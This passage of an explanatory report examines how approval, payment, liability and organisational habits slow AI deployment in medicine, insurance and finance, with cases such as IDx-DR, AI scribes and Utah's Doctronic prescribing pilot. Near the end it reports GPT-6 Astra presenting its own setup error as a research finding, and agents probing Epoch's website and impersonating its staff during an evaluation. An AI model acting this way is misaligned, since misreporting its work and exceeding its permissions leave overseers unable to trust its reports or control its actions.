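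Among the 12,668 papers that could be scored, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, two Anthropic models a generation apart. The gap was growing by about four points a year. Even so, an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Only 21.2% of full papers on models with a reasoning mode reported whether it was switched on.

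The 10.45 figure may be too high. Most papers don't give a testing date, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated it, and an estimate that is too late makes the gap look larger. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who report their dates may also be more careful to test recent models, so the true figure for all papers could lie between the two. Gringras and Salahshoor also didn't repeat any tests with newer models. They write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth," because a better model might fail in the same way.

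Their argument does weaken some of the evidence against medical AI. Mirugwe cites a 2025 review of 83 studies in which generative AI made the right diagnosis 52.1% of the time, 15.8 percentage points below expert physicians. The review covers only models that existed before it was published, so it is poor evidence of what AI could do by late 2026. Mirugwe also warns that the studies varied widely and most had a high risk of bias.

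The Epic studies tested software that hospitals were using, so the objection doesn't apply to them. The best current model is the right basis for forecasting AI's abilities, but the effects on patients depend on which version hospitals have installed. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original sepsis model in August 2025, about three years after Epic released its replacement.

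## How do law, payment and organisation set the pace of deployment?

A system that works can still wait years for a regulator to permit it, an insurer to pay for it or a hospital to change how its staff work. These delays often overlap, so it helps forecasters to identify which constraint has to be removed before use can grow. Removing any other constraint changes very little, as Arizona's light rules for driverless cars showed.

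| Constraint | How it causes delay | Sign that it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Nobody may sell or use the system for the purpose | Use jumps after permission, or is already high where the law requires none |
| Payment | The user bears the cost and someone else gets the benefit | A permitted product sits unused until somebody sets an adequate fee |
| Liability | Whoever relies on the output may have to pay for its errors | People use the system but insist that a professional signs |
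| Organisation | Staff, rooms and schedules suit the old method | Use varies widely between organisations with the same rules and fees |

### Approval for software that assists and software that acts

Most medical AI in the United States reaches the market by clearance. The maker must show that the new product is about as safe and effective as a "predicate", a device already legally on sale for the same purpose. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days of its own review time. If there is no predicate, the maker of a lower-risk device can request De Novo classification, which has a target of 150 days and usually needs more evidence. A device authorised this way becomes a predicate, so later products of the same kind can use the easier clearance route.

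Software that assists a doctor has many predicates (similar devices already legally on the market), while software that acts alone has few. The maker of assistive software can also argue that the doctor will catch many of its mistakes. When software acts alone, its mistakes reach the patient, so its maker has to show that it is accurate without help and that ordinary staff can operate it. A 2016 law widened the difference by exempting some decision-support software from device rules, but only if a professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, but it gives other developers a strong reason to keep a person in charge.

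In the EU, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs a certificate from an independent body, and the requirements rise with the harm a mistake could do. The EU's AI Act also classes AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs such a certificate, or is used for certain sensitive purposes such as credit scoring and recruitment. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs and design the systems so that people can oversee them.

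As passed in 2024, the Act was to apply these duties to the listed purposes from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. EU negotiators agreed in 2026 to postpone the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The high-risk duties therefore can't explain why European hospitals have been slow to use AI so far, though some companies may have held back in anticipation of them. Under the older device rules, ChestLink and Vara's software both received permission to report some scans without a radiologist.

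### An eye test with permission but few users

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, was the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage that can cause blindness if it isn't treated in time. Many people with diabetes don't have the regular eye examinations they are supposed to have. With the software, a family doctor's staff can take the photographs and get a result within minutes, without a specialist looking at the images first. The result is either a referral to an eye specialist or advice to test again in a year.

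*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of software for detecting diabetic eye disease on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The operators had never photographed retinas before. Measured against an expert reading centre's assessments of more detailed images, the software caught 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. Both results beat the researchers' preset targets. The software also produced a result for 96% of patients, which matters because a test that often fails would send people back to the specialist's waiting list.

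| Gate | When IDx-DR passed it |
|---|---|
| Trial in primary care | 2017 |
| FDA authorisation (De Novo) | April 2018 |
| Permanent billing code | January 2021 |
| National Medicare payment rate | January 2022 |

The FDA decided in about three months, but the test did not get its own permanent billing code, which doctors use to claim payment, until almost three years later. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, took another year to set a national rate of about $45 per test.

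*Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports 15,097 claims for AI tests for diabetic retinopathy, including competing products, in a large claims database searched from January 2018 to June 2023. About 38 million Americans have diabetes. Even if the database captured only one test in ten, the total would be about 150,000 in two and a half years, enough to test under 0.2% of those people each year. The data are now old and leave out clinics that used the software without billing for it, but they show that use was far from routine five years after authorisation.

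The fee helps to explain why. Suppose a clinic spends $15,000 a year on the camera, software and staff time. At $45 a test, it needs about 333 tests a year to break even. A doctor with 2,000 patients would have about 230 with diabetes, so the test would lose money even if all of them took it every year. A large clinic could easily cover the cost. The only AI procedure with more claims in the study was an analysis of heart scans, which had 67,306 claims and for which Medicare pays roughly $1,000. That product had been on sale longer and works alongside a doctor, so the fee may not account for all the difference.

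Deployment also depends on how clinics organise their work. In a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes, Wolf and colleagues (2024) offered half of them the AI test during a routine diabetes visit and referred the other half to an eye specialist. All of the first group completed the examination, compared with 22% of the second. The software can't produce that gain unless a clinic finds a room for the camera, trains someone to use it and adds the test to the visit. Approval was the main constraint on IDx-DR until 2018, followed by payment until 2022. Since then, the main constraint has probably been a combination of the low fee and the work of fitting the test into a clinic.

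### Notes that needed no approval

AI note-taking software, often called an ambient scribe, listens to a consultation and drafts the medical record, which the doctor corrects and signs. Because these products record a visit and don't diagnose, companies have generally sold them without FDA review. They also need no billing code, since a hospital can pay for them from its own budget.

AI scribes spread quickly. Poon and colleagues (2025) surveyed 43 American health systems in late 2024 and found that all were at least testing or introducing them. Of these systems, 53% reported a high degree of success with AI for documentation, compared with 19% for AI in radiology, where products had been on sale for much longer. At The Permanente Medical Group in California, 7,260 doctors used a scribe in about 2.6 million consultations over 63 weeks from October 2023.

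The benefits have been modest. Permanente estimated that its doctors saved 15,791 hours, or about 22 seconds per consultation. In a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, Lukac and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to neither. One product cut the time spent on each note by 9.5% compared with the control group, and the other made no clear difference. Doctors used the software in only about 30% of their visits. Other research suggests that scribes make doctors feel less exhausted, which may matter more to a hospital than the time saved.

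AI scribes reached most large health systems in about two years, while the eye test had barely spread after five, even though scribes had a smaller proven benefit. The two differ in more than approval and payment. A faulty note is easier to correct than a missed eye disease. A scribe also leaves the rest of the visit unchanged and benefits the doctor who has to change habits.

### Utah's waiver

In January 2026, Utah let a company called Doctronic begin automating part of prescribing, one of the most tightly restricted tasks in medicine. Its software asks patients about a medicine they already take, checks a national pharmacy database and decides whether to renew the prescription. A 2024 state law lets officials temporarily waive specific rules so that companies can test AI under supervision.

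The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's software to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances. Utah agreed not to enforce its licensing rules against the software, or its professional conduct rules against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year.

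Human checking was to decrease in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor would approve each renewal before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor would review every decision after it was made. After that, a doctor would check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Only the later phases would count as unsupervised use.

Utah gave permission on thin evidence. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study its proposal relied on, which compared the software with doctors in 500 urgent-care consultations. The software's first diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The study tested diagnosis of new complaints, not decisions about whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug, so the pilot was also the first real validation of the product for its authorised use.

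In May, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and passed the other 28% to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest, which a second doctor then reviewed. At least one of the two doctors was satisfied with 97% of the recommended renewals, and neither was satisfied with the remaining 3%, or about 2% of all requests. Doctors thought the AI had been overly cautious in 31% of the cases it passed on.

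These numbers are encouraging but limited. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has begun an independent review. The doctors also judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it had failed to ask about. And the numbers measure agreement with doctors rather than benefit to patients, a weakness they share with the tests of IBM's Watson.

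After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious incidents in its update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, and rated the disagreements between AI and doctors as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. Outside testers had found ways a malicious user might exploit the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

In August, seven months after the launch, a doctor was still approving every renewal. Either fewer than 250 patients had used the service or the state wanted more evidence before moving on. Utah removed the legal barrier very early, but most of the agreement's first term had passed with only small-scale, supervised use. The checks planned for later may also have become lighter. The signed agreement requires a review of every case in the second phase, but Fierce Healthcare describes a review of only 10%. The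 office can approve such changes in writing.

Utah has meanwhile allowed other companies' software to do more. In autumn 2026 it let Nolla Health's software issue initial prescriptions for acne creams, with a doctor approving them for the first 100 patients and reviewing them daily for the next 500. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the software can choose only from pre-approved treatments and that, according to the company, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations.

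A state can't waive federal law, and Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in the same article, asks whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs FDA review. The same question applies to Doctronic, whose executives regard the AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate. They would not say whether they had approached the FDA (ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026)). The agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). A company that relies on the FDA not intervening has weaker permission than IDx-DR had in 2018, because a new administration could reverse that position.

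Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services. *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, by the law firm Quarles, notes that some states have instead passed laws reserving professional licences for humans. A forecast that "AI will prescribe medicines in the United States" could therefore come true in Utah while nearly all Americans still have no access to AI prescribing.

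### Who pays for a mistake?

When a doctor uses AI advice and a patient comes to harm, the patient can usually sue the doctor, who has malpractice insurance. If software acts alone, it is less clear who is responsible. The patient might sue the developer, the clinic or the doctor whose name is on the prescription, and courts have decided few such cases. Utah's agreement with Doctronic preserves an injured patient's right to sue but doesn't settle who would have to pay. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello of Stanford calls the contract murky on Doctronic's accountability for injuries.

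Insurers respond to this uncertainty by excluding AI from cover. Mousa's article on radiology describes malpractice policies that cover only readings a physician has reviewed and exclude diagnoses made by software alone. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drew up an "absolute" AI exclusion for company directors' and professional liability policies, though not for doctors' malpractice cover. It applies to claims arising from any use of AI. Insurers set premiums from past claims, and autonomous AI has hardly any. Hospitals that can't get cover won't use the software without a physician's review, so the claims history insurers need doesn't build up.

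A developer can break this circle by accepting liability for its AI's errors. The American Medical Association holds that developers of autonomous AI should do so, and Politico reported at the launch in Utah that Doctronic had bought a malpractice policy covering its AI. The maker of IDx-DR accepted liability from the start, but the system still had few users, so liability probably did not hold it back. Liability looks like a stronger constraint in radiology, where hospitals use plenty of AI but a doctor signs nearly every report.

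### New motors in old factories

Even with permission, payment and insurance, an organisation may gain little from a technology until it reorganises its work. The economic historian Paul David made the best-known case for this in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took about two more decades to reach half.

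In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. Owners built upwards and packed machines close to the shafts. Many of the first to electrify replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept everything else, which saved some fuel but not much more. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories could then spread over a single floor, arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. That usually required a new building, and few owners would abandon a sound factory to get one. Productivity growth in manufacturing rose sharply in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the acceleration to the spread of individual machine motors.

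AI note-taking resembles the big motor in the old factory, since the visit stays the same and the saving is small. The eye test is closer to the new layout, because it moves an examination from one clinic to another and changes who does it. The analogy is a reason to expect a long delay only where a similar reorganisation is necessary. Hospitals can install software without rebuilding, and we can't estimate from one historical case how many years the change will take. The comparison does suggest that new clinics and firms are worth watching, because they have no old layout to protect.

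### Protecting patients or protecting doctors?

These delays may protect the public from bad products or protect existing professionals from competition. Much of the evidence for the first view comes from products that did not have to pass a review before release. Epic's original sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA review, and researchers later found weaknesses in it at Michigan. If a regulator had required a test at an outside hospital, it could have exposed the problem before the model went on sale. In driving, California also protected the public when it suspended Cruise's permits.

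The best evidence for the second view comes from earlier disputes between human professions. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) compared American states that let nurse practitioners work and prescribe independently with states that required a doctor's supervision. The stricter rules raised the price of a routine child health check by 3% to 16%, and the researchers found no improvement in infant mortality or malpractice premiums. These are crude measures of quality, but they should have shown some improvement if supervision had prevented much serious harm. Payment can also protect incumbents, as in the model described earlier, where providers lose income when AI displaces their reviews.

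Concern for patients and professional self-interest could both explain the dispute in Utah. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for Doctronic's prescription-refill pilot to stop. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that a professional must check every refill for side effects, drug interactions and treatments that no longer work. It also complained that it learned of the pilot only after it had started. These risks are real, and the board had good reason to expect a say. But its members belong to the professions whose work the software would do, and their letter gives no figures on harm from refills.

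It also compares the software with careful practice rather than typical practice. Doctronic's proposal says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical contact. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered the same comparison in May. In examining whether the AI should need access to a patient's health records, it weighed the advantages of access against the information that prescribers across the country routinely have. If human doctors often renew without the full record, requiring it only of software would hold AI to a stricter standard.

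Utah refused to suspend the pilot. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that doctors were still reviewing every decision and that medical specialists had vetted the plan, and it invited the board to examine the data. The two sides have since set up a joint working group. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) he calls the state's approach a "flawed regulatory playbook" and wants AI systems to meet common standards before they practise, as doctors must.

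Whether a rule changes with the evidence is a reasonable guide to which purpose it serves. Utah's phases tie the amount of human checking to the AI's measured performance, so checking can decrease if the AI proves safe and increase if it doesn't. A rule that requires a professional's signature regardless of the results is harder to justify as protection, particularly when patients would otherwise get no care.

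## Do the reasons for delay apply to language-model agents?

Most AI systems that have reached regulated work so far do one job. IDx-DR examines retinas, and Waymo's software drives cars. A language-model agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. The same agent might prepare a tax return and process an insurance claim. This generality should help AI reach users sooner. It does much less to shorten the wait for permission to act without a professional's check, because the law usually grants that permission for a particular use, however capable the software is in general.

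### The case for continued delay

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow change in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the economy over decades. They put two steps before adoption and diffusion: invention, which produces new methods such as large language models, and innovation, which turns those methods into products.

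They argue that a breakthrough in methods doesn't speed up the later steps much, because developers need to learn from real use before they can improve a product. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, played against itself and became better at chess than any human within a few hours. Self-driving software improved through a similar loop, in which better software could drive in more places and so collect better data. That loop took more than two decades, because developers can't let cars crash millions of times to learn from it.

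Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference between being able to do a task and doing it reliably the "capability-reliability gap". They expect it to hold back agents even in customer service, where a mistake does less harm than a car crash but still too much for agents to learn freely by trial and error. Organisations also leave much of their knowledge unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the work of making agents reliable in each sector, and sometimes in each firm.

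Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that slow diffusion "will continue to be the norm" for tasks with serious consequences. They also want governments to regulate new high-stakes uses as they appear, so their forecast is partly a recommendation. That makes it hard to score, because a government that quickly allowed agents into medicine would be rejecting their advice as well as proving their prediction wrong. They give no probabilities. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they expect the world in 2027 to look "pretty much like the world in 2025", but they don't say how to measure that.

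Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, reached a similar view from experience. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled a faultless ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car in about 2014, when he thought the technology was very close. He now speaks of a "demo-to-product gap", which he thinks is widest where failure has serious consequences.

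Karpathy calls the work in between a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99% of the time has two. By his account, each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. He estimates that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there.

Even a small chance of error at each step can make an agent likely to fail, because its tasks have many steps. If a task has 50 steps and an error in any of them spoils the result, an agent that gets each step right with probability p finishes correctly with probability p⁵⁰.

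| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 50 steps correctly |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% |

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. A good agent detects some of its own mistakes and tries again, so the true figures may be better. But an agent can also build on an early misunderstanding until the whole result is wrong.

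### The case for a shorter delay

One general model can read contracts, write code and summarise medical records, whereas radiologists have to use separate products for different tasks. A firm that has installed a general model for one purpose can therefore try it on another the same afternoon. An agent also needs no special equipment on site, because it runs in a data centre and users reach it through computers they already own. Waymo, by contrast, has to buy and maintain every car it adds. Data centres limit how many agents can run at once, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

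Agents might also do some of the work of fitting themselves into an organisation. Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life*, a mostly sympathetic analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, suggests that AI might adapt to the job, whereas firms had to rearrange jobs around earlier technologies. Patel compares AI to an experienced immigrant, who finds a place in the economy without anyone planning it. Karpathy replied that this comparison assumes a sudden jump to very capable AI, which he doesn't expect.

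Patel's comparison of agents to immigrants helps explain delays in regulated work, though this is not quite how Patel intended it. A surgeon who moves to another country may have all the necessary skill and still wait years for a licence. Similarly, an agent can learn a hospital's software and read its manuals, but it can't give itself access to patients' records or decide who will be accountable for its mistakes.

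Newman also suggests that adventurous firms could force others to adopt agents faster. A start-up or a lightly regulated country might use agents freely and outcompete everyone else, as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws. This is more plausible for bookkeeping than for surgery. A firm that lowers its prices by taking legal risks can usually do so only until a regulator or an injured customer takes action against it.

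### How much does a falling price help?

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost for AI to reach a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, which compounds to about a 13-fold fall each year. The estimate covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman found that the prices of electricity, computing, batteries and DNA sequencing never fell so fast.

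*The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall in price at five- to tenfold a year, and cites earlier work that found a 24.5-fold annual fall on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on another. Individual cases can be steeper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, describe a science exam on which the cost of a 75% score fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. The fall was 750-fold, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate.

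In regulated work, software is often a small part of the total cost. For example, if an agent prepares a tax return for $5 and an accountant spends $50 worth of time checking it, a 13-fold drop in the agent's price cuts the total from $55 to $50.38, or about 8%. Dropping the accountant's check would save $50. Cheaper AI therefore makes it more tempting to remove the professional, but it doesn't provide permission to do so or evidence that doing so is safe.

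Firms could also spend the saving on reliability. For the old price of one attempt, a firm could have an agent do the same return 13 times and send it to a person only if the results differ. This would catch occasional mistakes but miss any that the model makes every time.

### Are agents like self-driving cars?

One of Patel's objections to Karpathy's comparison with self-driving cars was that much of the delay in self-driving came from developing basic perception and common sense, such as recognising that a person waving in the road wants the car to stop. Patel argued that language models already have a good deal of common sense, so moving an agent into a new profession might be like taking today's Waymo to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy was not convinced that the models provide so much without further work, and said they still have many gaps.

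Patel also suggested that most work tolerates mistakes better than driving does. Karpathy answered that a fault in important software can expose the private data of millions of people, so the harm has almost no upper limit. Speed makes this worse, because an agent that makes one serious mistake in what would be seven years of a person's work could make it much sooner by working continuously.

Karpathy largely accepted the remaining difference, that digital work is far easier to change than anything physical and should adapt faster. But he expected law, insurance and public reaction to slow agents too, just as people in San Francisco have disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on them.

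The early history of driverless cars, when the technology itself was the main obstacle, supports Patel more than the later history does. General models have removed much of that obstacle for office tasks. But Waymo had a problem with freeway roadworks, an unusual situation, in 2026 after years of successful service, and generally competent agents could still fail in similar ways.

### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

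Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He thinks the main disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter that self-improvement wouldn't produce superintelligence, because many of the limits on building and using AI lie outside the system and a better design can't remove them. They concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement arrives.

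In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) finds that much of the evidence fits the "normal" view but takes the same objection seriously. Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says no job from 2022 can yet "be performed end-to-end by AI". Thompson also reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that self-improvement will begin by 2028.

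Critics also dispute how fast AI is already spreading. Some think Narayanan and Kapoor should have compared AI with search engines and smartphones, which spread over years, instead of the personal computer, which took decades. Others say that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about whether AI is a normal technology. They may be right, but anyone forecasting AI use in hospitals or courts still needs to know how fast those institutions adopt technology.

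Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but it matters more how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Their best example is ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which spend longer on a problem before answering. Almost a year after their release, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day.

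What happened next weakens their point. With GPT-5, OpenAI made ChatGPT choose automatically when to use a thinking model, and use of those models rose dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly count this as good product design, but it also removed a barrier for all of one supplier's users at once, without any of them having to learn a new habit. Hospitals, like the factories in the electricity story, could not have been rebuilt that quickly.

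Their answer about professionals is stronger. Critics cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but many of those uses were mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Use has probably grown since then, but a doctor who asks for a second opinion is still in charge.

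### Agents on real work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested agents on tasks its staff do, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. Its researchers marked the results against the standard they expect of an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the agent.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October 2026 round with averages of 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it, and the models may have earned most of their marks on the easier requirements, so the scores don't mean that the models could do 65% of the job.

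An agent that presents its own error as a finding would be particularly dangerous in regulated work. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A supervisor who read only the conclusion might have believed it. To catch the error, someone had to check how the agent had set up the experiment, which takes much longer than reading a summary.

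*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that newer models did better in November, but none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A forecaster who knew only the benchmark scores would not have predicted this gap. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to stick with their first attempt and struggled to identify the main findings.

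The headline result slightly understates what models can do. Before the October results came out, Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers drop each task as soon as a model masters it, models will always fail the tasks that remain. Epoch is also one small organisation with high standards, and its work needs no licence.

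The Remote Labor Index, a test based on freelance projects, covers a wider range of work. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, its 240 projects include architecture, video and data analysis, and are worth $144,000 in total. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human judges compare each result with a professional's work and count the project as automated if the agent's version is at least as good.

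The best agent's score rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in about eight months, or from 6 projects to about 39. It still failed on about five projects in six, so Karpathy's gap between demonstration and product was wide even without regulation, but it was closing quickly. If that continues, in a few years more of the delay will come from licences, liability and the organisation of work, and less from technical weakness.

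### Patients who ask a chatbot

Many people already get medical advice from AI without seeing a professional. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health, and that the subject accounted for over 5% of all messages. These figures include questions about insurance bills as well as symptoms. By comparison, the first phase of Utah's pilot was meant to cover prescriptions for a few hundred patients.

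No regulator approved chatbots as a medical service, because companies offer them for general use and tell people to consult a doctor. As with legal questions, unsupervised use by the public has come first, and patients are usually less able than doctors to spot a bad answer.

The best trial of this kind of use gave discouraging results. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the full description directly, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who used their usual methods, such as a search engine. Some people left out important details, and others did not pick the right suggestion from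 several.

The models in that trial dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The comparison with other sources is still the right one, because many people who ask a chatbot would otherwise have searched the web or done nothing. The trial also shows that a test of the model alone can be a very poor predictor of what happens when the public uses it.

Consumers can bypass a professional only for advice. A chatbot can suggest that a rash needs an antibiotic, but in most places a patient still needs a licensed professional to get the antibiotic, a scan or an operation. So a forecast about "AI in medicine" could come true for advice many years before it comes true for treatment.

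### Who signs off?

Banks, insurers and tax firms are starting to use agents, but in most published examples a person is still responsible for the result. In Australia, the insurer Allianz introduced a system of seven agents in 2025 to handle claims of under A$500 for food that spoiled during power cuts. According to Allianz, the agents check the policy, the weather and signs of fraud in less than five minutes, and a claims handler then decides whether to pay. Allianz kept a person in charge even though this is among the simplest regulated decisions an insurer makes, since the sums are small and the facts are easy to check.

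In January 2026, Medicare began a trial in six states in which technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments. Some of that AI may not be language-model agents. Medicare requires a licensed clinician to make any final decision to refuse a request, so a human checks the decisions where a mistake would hurt the patient most. But the companies receive a share of the money the reviews save, so they profit from refusals, and the clinicians who sign those refusals work within that payment arrangement.

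CNBC reported in February 2026 that Goldman Sachs was developing agents with Anthropic to account for trades and vet new clients. The bank had not yet put them into service. Both jobs are close to the bank's regulated duties, unlike the marketing emails that make up much of businesses' AI use. The bank will still answer to its regulators for the results.

In 2025 the accounting firm EY announced 150 agents to support 80,000 tax staff in collecting data, reviewing documents and preparing filings. American law requires a person who is paid to prepare a tax return to sign it, but an agent could do nearly all of the preparation without any change in that law. Firms might therefore need fewer preparers even if a person still signed every return.

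Most of these accounts come from the companies themselves, which rarely announce projects that fail. The accounts do fit the earlier pattern in radiology and Utah, where AI does more of the work and a professional still makes the final decision. Automated lending is an exception, but it generally relies on older statistical models, and American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. A lender can get those reasons from a scoring formula, but it is harder to show that a language model's explanation gives the real reason for a refusal.

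### New reasons for caution

An older medical AI system can fail only in limited ways. A sepsis model may give a patient the wrong score, but it can't log in to another hospital's computers. An agent with access to software tools can take actions nobody asked for, and in 2026 agents from several companies did so on real systems. Epoch AI described one case in November, in which agents probed its website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff during an outside company's evaluation, though they reached no private data.

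Incidents like this give regulators and insurers a reason to be cautious that did not apply to earlier tools. Someone now has to show both that an agent does its assigned task well and that it won't do anything else. The second is harder to prove because no one can list everything else it might do. The usual remedy is to restrict the agent, as Utah did with Doctronic's software. Such limits make an agent safer and easier to insure, but they also remove much of the advantage of generality by turning a general system into a narrow product that needs its own approval.

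New models also come out so often that a developer could replace the underlying model before the FDA had finished reviewing the old one. Epoch tested Fable 5.1 in its October round and Fable 5.2 in November. The FDA lets makers agree on some changes with it in advance, but that works best when both sides can predict what will change. A hospital may have to choose between an outdated model that has evidence behind it and a better model that doesn't yet have any.

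Insurers also worry that thousands of clinics using one model could make the same mistake on the same day, which two doctors rarely do. An insurer can cover many small, unrelated losses out of its premiums, but thousands of simultaneous claims from a single fault are much harder to cover. This risk grows as more firms rely on the same few models.

### AI companies' own research

AI companies face few of these obstacles when they use agents in their own research. Nobody needs a licence to write code or run an experiment on a language model. The company that pays for the agent also gets the benefit, and its staff can reorganise their work without asking an insurer. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, says OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is soaring.

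In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes from early evidence that agents can't yet take over AI research altogether. The obstacle is the agents' limited ability, so the delays in radiology, driving and law are poor evidence of how long it will last. Someone can accept that hospitals deploy AI slowly and still expect AI research to speed up sharply.

Faster research would affect regulated work mainly by making AI able to do a task sooner. It might also shorten the lag between capability and deployment a little, for example if better models produced convincing evidence of safety sooner. But it would not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for two years.

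### Which causes of delay remain?

| Cause of delay | For agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to act without a professional | Carries over | The law approves particular uses, whatever the model's general ability |
| Liability for mistakes | Carries over | Somebody must still pay, and insurers have few past claims to go on |
| Proof that serious errors are rare | Carries over | Rare errors take many cases to measure, however clever the system |
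| Limits on courts' and clients' attention | Carries over | Cheaper drafting gives people more to read |
| Reorganising work | Weakens somewhat | Agents can use existing software but can't reassign responsibility |
| Building a separate product for each task | Weakens | One model serves many jobs, unless a regulator requires narrow limits |
| Equipment and running costs | Weakens | Users already own the computers, and prices are falling fast |
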